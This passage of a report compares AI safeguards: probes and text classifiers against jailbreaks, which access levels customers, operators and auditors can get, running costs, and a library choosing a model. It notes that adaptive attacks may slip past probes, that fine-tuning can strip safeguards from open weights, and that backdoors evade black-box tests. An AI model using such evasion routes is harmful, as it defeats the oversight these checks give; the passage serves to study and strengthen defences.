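In Anthropic's final system, the second stage doesn't overrule the probe. It averages the two detectors' scores (before the sigmoid), with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. Averaging helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. If each score has a random error with variance σ², and the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of a plain average is:

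variance = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose harmful exchanges score 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold on average, and the errors follow a bell curve. Each detector alone misses 6.7% of harmful exchanges. Averaging the two detectors' scores reduces this to 6.2% if ρ is 0.9, and to 3.1% if ρ is 0.3. The second detector is equally accurate in both cases, but when ρ is 0.9 it mostly makes the same mistakes as the first.

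Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in their 7,000 exchanges. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and a text classifier's scores was lower than that between two text classifiers' scores. The probe and the larger text classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers together. They chose the best weights for the combination on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

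This is the best argument for using activations even when a text classifier is just as accurate. The probe was trained on much the same examples as the classifiers, so the difference probably comes from its input. An operator could check for the same benefit by counting the attacks that both detectors miss. Two text guards built on different models might also make different mistakes, in which case an operator with only API access could get some of the same benefit at a higher running cost.

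The benefit may shrink against attackers who adapt to the defence. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks by attackers who had received no feedback from it. At least one successful attack still got through for 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks, compared with 77 without the probe. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to them. Anthropic's testers did attack the complete system, for an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a single method that worked on all eight questions.

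## Who can obtain each level of access, and at what price

Anthropic and Google can attach probes to their own models, Claude and Gemini, but a business that pays to use those models can't. The table shows what four kinds of organisation can usually obtain besides a model's answers.

| Who | Token probabilities | Fine-tuning | Activations and weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
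| Business using a closed model's interface | For a few models | For a few models | No | No |
| Operator running open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer published it |
| Outside evaluator of a closed model | By agreement | By agreement | No known case as of January 2026 | A description, by agreement |

The third row applies only to operators who run the model on hardware they control. A customer who uses an open-weight model through another company's interface gets only what that interface returns.

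### Token probabilities and fine-tuning in late 2026

Customers of the leading closed models can now rarely get token probabilities. OpenAI still lists them as an optional output of its interface, but its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the request whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so a customer who wants probabilities has to use GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off. The same rule applies to the temperature setting.

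Google used to promote access to Gemini's log-probabilities, and its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains step by step how to request them. Then a developer reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to two Gemini 3 models had started to fail that day. The code in the post suggests that the developer was using Gemini as a classifier. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that the interface was working as intended and no longer returned log-probabilities for Gemini 3 models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google limited its 2.5 models to customers who had already used them.

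Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, and it ignores most unsupported settings without an error message. An operator who moved a gray-box detector from OpenAI to this interface might not notice at first that the detector was no longer receiving log-probabilities.

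OpenAI is also making hosted fine-tuning harder to get. In May 2026, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used the service, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

Google, by contrast, announced general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026 in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, although that month's entries for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon don't mention fine-tuning. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several Llama models and Amazon's own, but only one Claude model, the old Claude 3 Haiku.

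These changes make some of the experimental evidence less useful to customers. The trained gray-box detectors LARS and GURI did well on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 respectively. OpenAI will shut down both models on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. An operator could collect probabilities from Luna with reasoning off, but would have to test the detectors again on that model.

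### What it costs to run open weights

Operators who run open weights avoid these restrictions but take on more work. A model with 24 billion weights, like the one Atrio and colleagues used for their Earth observation assistant, takes up 48 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, before it processes any text. Operators also have to install the model and keep the server running.

These costs stay much the same however many people use the model, while a closed interface charges for use. The two cost the same when the number of questions per month is:

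break-even = (server cost + extra staff cost) / price per question

Suppose a server costs $1,500 a month, half an engineer's time costs $6,000 a month, and a closed interface charges 1.5 cents per question. Running the server then costs the same as using the closed interface at 500,000 questions a month. These prices are invented, but they show how staff can cost a small service more than hardware.

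Fine-tuning costs extra. Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* distinguishes full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of parameters. LoRA costs less and needs fewer examples, but full fine-tuning can give better results.

Open weights also weaken the developer's control over safeguards. A filter such as Llama Guard runs separately from the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. Safeguards trained into the weights come with the copy, but its holder may be able to remove them by fine-tuning. An operator's own filter still works for its users, but the developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

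A closed interface has the opposite drawback, because customers have to accept the developer's safeguards along with the model. In its notes on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that generation may pause mid-answer for several seconds while classifiers check for cyber and biology misuse, and that the classifiers may sometimes interfere with legitimate work. A customer's own checks would add further delay.

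### Starting again when the model changes

An operator who switches to a new model can usually keep a safeguard that reads only text after testing it again, but an operator who uses a probe must run the labelled examples through the new model, train a new probe and choose a new threshold.

Whether old labels can be reused with a new model depends on the property. A label such as "harmful" describes a text, so it stays valid when the model changes. A label for an uncertainty detector records whether a particular model's answer was right. The new model will give different answers, so someone has to label those too. This also applies to black-box and gray-box detectors trained on right and wrong answers.

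Customers of closed models don't control when their model is replaced. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But it announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it on 8 October. Since then, the Gemini API has sent requests for version 3.7 to version 3.8. An operator who missed the announcement could be using a threshold on version 3.8 that they chose for version 3.7. With open weights, the operator can keep the old model for as long as they have hardware to run it.

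### What internal information can reveal

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold internal information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Carlini and colleagues (2024) that used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its activation vectors.

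This is possible because a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of activations. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and calculates their logits from two activations, a and b, as a, b, a + b and 2a − b:

- Activations of 2 and 1 give logits of 2, 1, 3 and 3.
- Activations of 1 and 3 give logits of 1, 3, 4 and −1.
- Activations of 3 and 4 give logits of 3, 4, 7 and 2.

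The third list of logits is the sum of the first two. Every other list an outsider collects will also be some combination of the first two, so the outsider can infer that the model has two activations at this point. With a real model, the outsider would need thousands of lists, and an interface that returns log-probabilities for only a few tokens makes the full lists harder to reconstruct.

Charnock and colleagues consider activations and gradients riskier still, because they might help someone recover parts of the weights. Secrecy may be one reason companies have stopped returning token probabilities, but the documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give a reason.

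### How much access auditors need

Outside evaluators can sometimes negotiate access that customers can't buy. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. If a fault appears on one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of finding it. An evaluator who can search using gradients or alter the activations directly may find it much sooner.

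In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024), Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because a tool's behaviour is more direct evidence of discrimination than its training data. Black-box tests can show that a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, whereas biased training data would only suggest that the tool might discriminate. These tests also protect trade secrets, cost less, and can continue unchanged when a company replaces the model.

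Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a tool treats men and women equally, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. The auditor has the burden of proof if the law presumes that the tool is fair, and the company has it if the law presumes the opposite. The threshold for "very unlikely" sets the rate of false accusations. At 5%, about one fair tool in 20 would fail by chance. Once the test is fixed, the auditor can work out what evidence it needs and ask for enough access to collect it.

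The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough. It can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so auditors may also need log-probabilities or other information. But Cen and Alur doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training process, because audits tailored to each system would be hard to repeat on a large scale.

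How much access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim being tested. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor can measure differences in selection rates from the tool's decisions and the applicants' groups. A claim that a model can never help someone build a weapon is much harder to test from outside, because failing to find the behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger for such claims.

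### Three access levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and includes everything from the level before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and written reasoning; versions from different stages of training; versions without safety training; control over safety filters | Fine-tuning on any data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the safety filters |
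| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; safeguards and their performance | Tool configurations; sampling settings; methods of internal tests | Detailed make-up of the training data; full reports of internal tests; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

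The last row refers to the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code allows three standards but doesn't specify what access each involves. Charnock and colleagues used public information to match their own levels to the standards, and they acknowledge that the Code is open to other readings. They also warn that meeting the first or second standard doesn't guarantee compliance.

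They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and Level 2 for significant jumps in capability. Level 3 might suit a model whose release depends on test results. They believe companies could offer Level 2 now, because legal agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers can limit the security risks. Companies would still need staff to set up these protections and supervise the evaluators.

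Some of the labels are imprecise. Level 1 is called "black-box", but its evaluators can switch off safety filters and test a version of the model without safety training, which ordinary customers cannot do. Level 1's time requirement comes from the Code and is longer than some evaluators have received. For example, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

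Some of the precedents for Level 2 have also weakened since January 2026. Charnock and colleagues support Level 2 partly by noting that companies had previously offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities. OpenAI has since restricted fine-tuning, and many newer models don't provide log-probabilities. A company can still give evaluators special access, but evaluators can no longer assume that the public interface will offer these features.

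### From testing a model to safeguarding it

Only some of these arguments also apply to safeguards. An evaluator can spend days searching for one serious failure, perhaps by fine-tuning the model or altering its activations, but a safeguard has to judge every request, usually within a fraction of a second. So a white-box attack that reveals a hidden danger doesn't show that a white-box safeguard would work better in daily use.

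The argument for tests that work on any model applies well to operators, who also need safeguards that still work when the model changes. Cen and Alur's argument about evidence applies less well, because an auditor who accuses a company needs to show what the system did, while an operator can act on a weaker signal. For example, a probe that is right 80% of the time may be good enough for deciding whether to send an answer to a person for review.

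A company can protect its secrets by making a handful of evaluators sign agreements, work on its premises and use accounts that expire, but it can't easily do this with thousands of customers, some of whom may be competitors. It could instead run the probe itself and return only a score, which would give customers some of the benefit of white-box access. Customers would have to trust the score, but an evaluator with Level 3 access could check whether it was reliable.

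### A library chooses a model

Suppose a university library wants an assistant that answers questions from its collection of papers and cites the papers it uses. The library expects 20,000 questions a month. It first considers a closed model whose interface returns only text, then an open-weight model run on its own server. The open-weight model's developer has not published the training data.

| Property | Safeguards with the closed interface | Further safeguards with open weights |
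|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Saving answers to repeated questions; voting; testing with reworded questions | Repeatable serving software; consistency training |
| Uncertainty | Comparing several answers; asking for confidence in several candidates; consulting a second model | Detectors trained on token probabilities; probes |
| Fairness | Paired tests; instructions; hiding names and institutions | Editing activations; fine-tuning |
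| Attribution | Checking citations; altering documents; removing passages and counting how often a statement returns | Removing passages and measuring the change in a statement's probability; tracing how the model decides to cite |

To keep its answers consistent, the library could store each one and return it when somebody asks the same question again. It would have to delete stored answers when relevant papers arrive or a journal retracts one. Storing answers wouldn't help a researcher who needs to rerun thousands of different prompts and get identical results. The library would need control of the serving software to offer that.

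One way to detect uncertainty with the closed model is to ask every question five times and warn the user when the answers disagree. At 1.5 cents per answer, this would raise the monthly bill from $300 to $1,500. A probe on the open model would need only one answer per question, but the server and extra staff would cost $7,500 at the prices used earlier.

The library could test fairness by giving the assistant the same abstract twice, once attributed to a famous university and once to a little-known one, and comparing the relevance ratings. If the ratings differ, the library can simply hide the institution, which works with either model. Editing the activations might also work, but the hiring experiments provide little evidence of how well it would reduce bias based on prestige.

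Open weights add least for attribution, because the library controls the documents whether or not the weights are open, and it lacks the training data either way. Measuring probabilities would only make it easier to find out which passages the model relied on.

The library should also prepare for a change of model. It could keep 300 test questions and have librarians mark the new model's answers. At two minutes per answer, this would take ten hours each time. With the closed model, the provider would decide when the library had to do this work.

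At 20,000 questions a month, the closed interface is the sensible choice unless the library's researchers need exactly repeatable output. If only a few do, the library could rent a server with an open model for their project and keep the closed model for everyone else.
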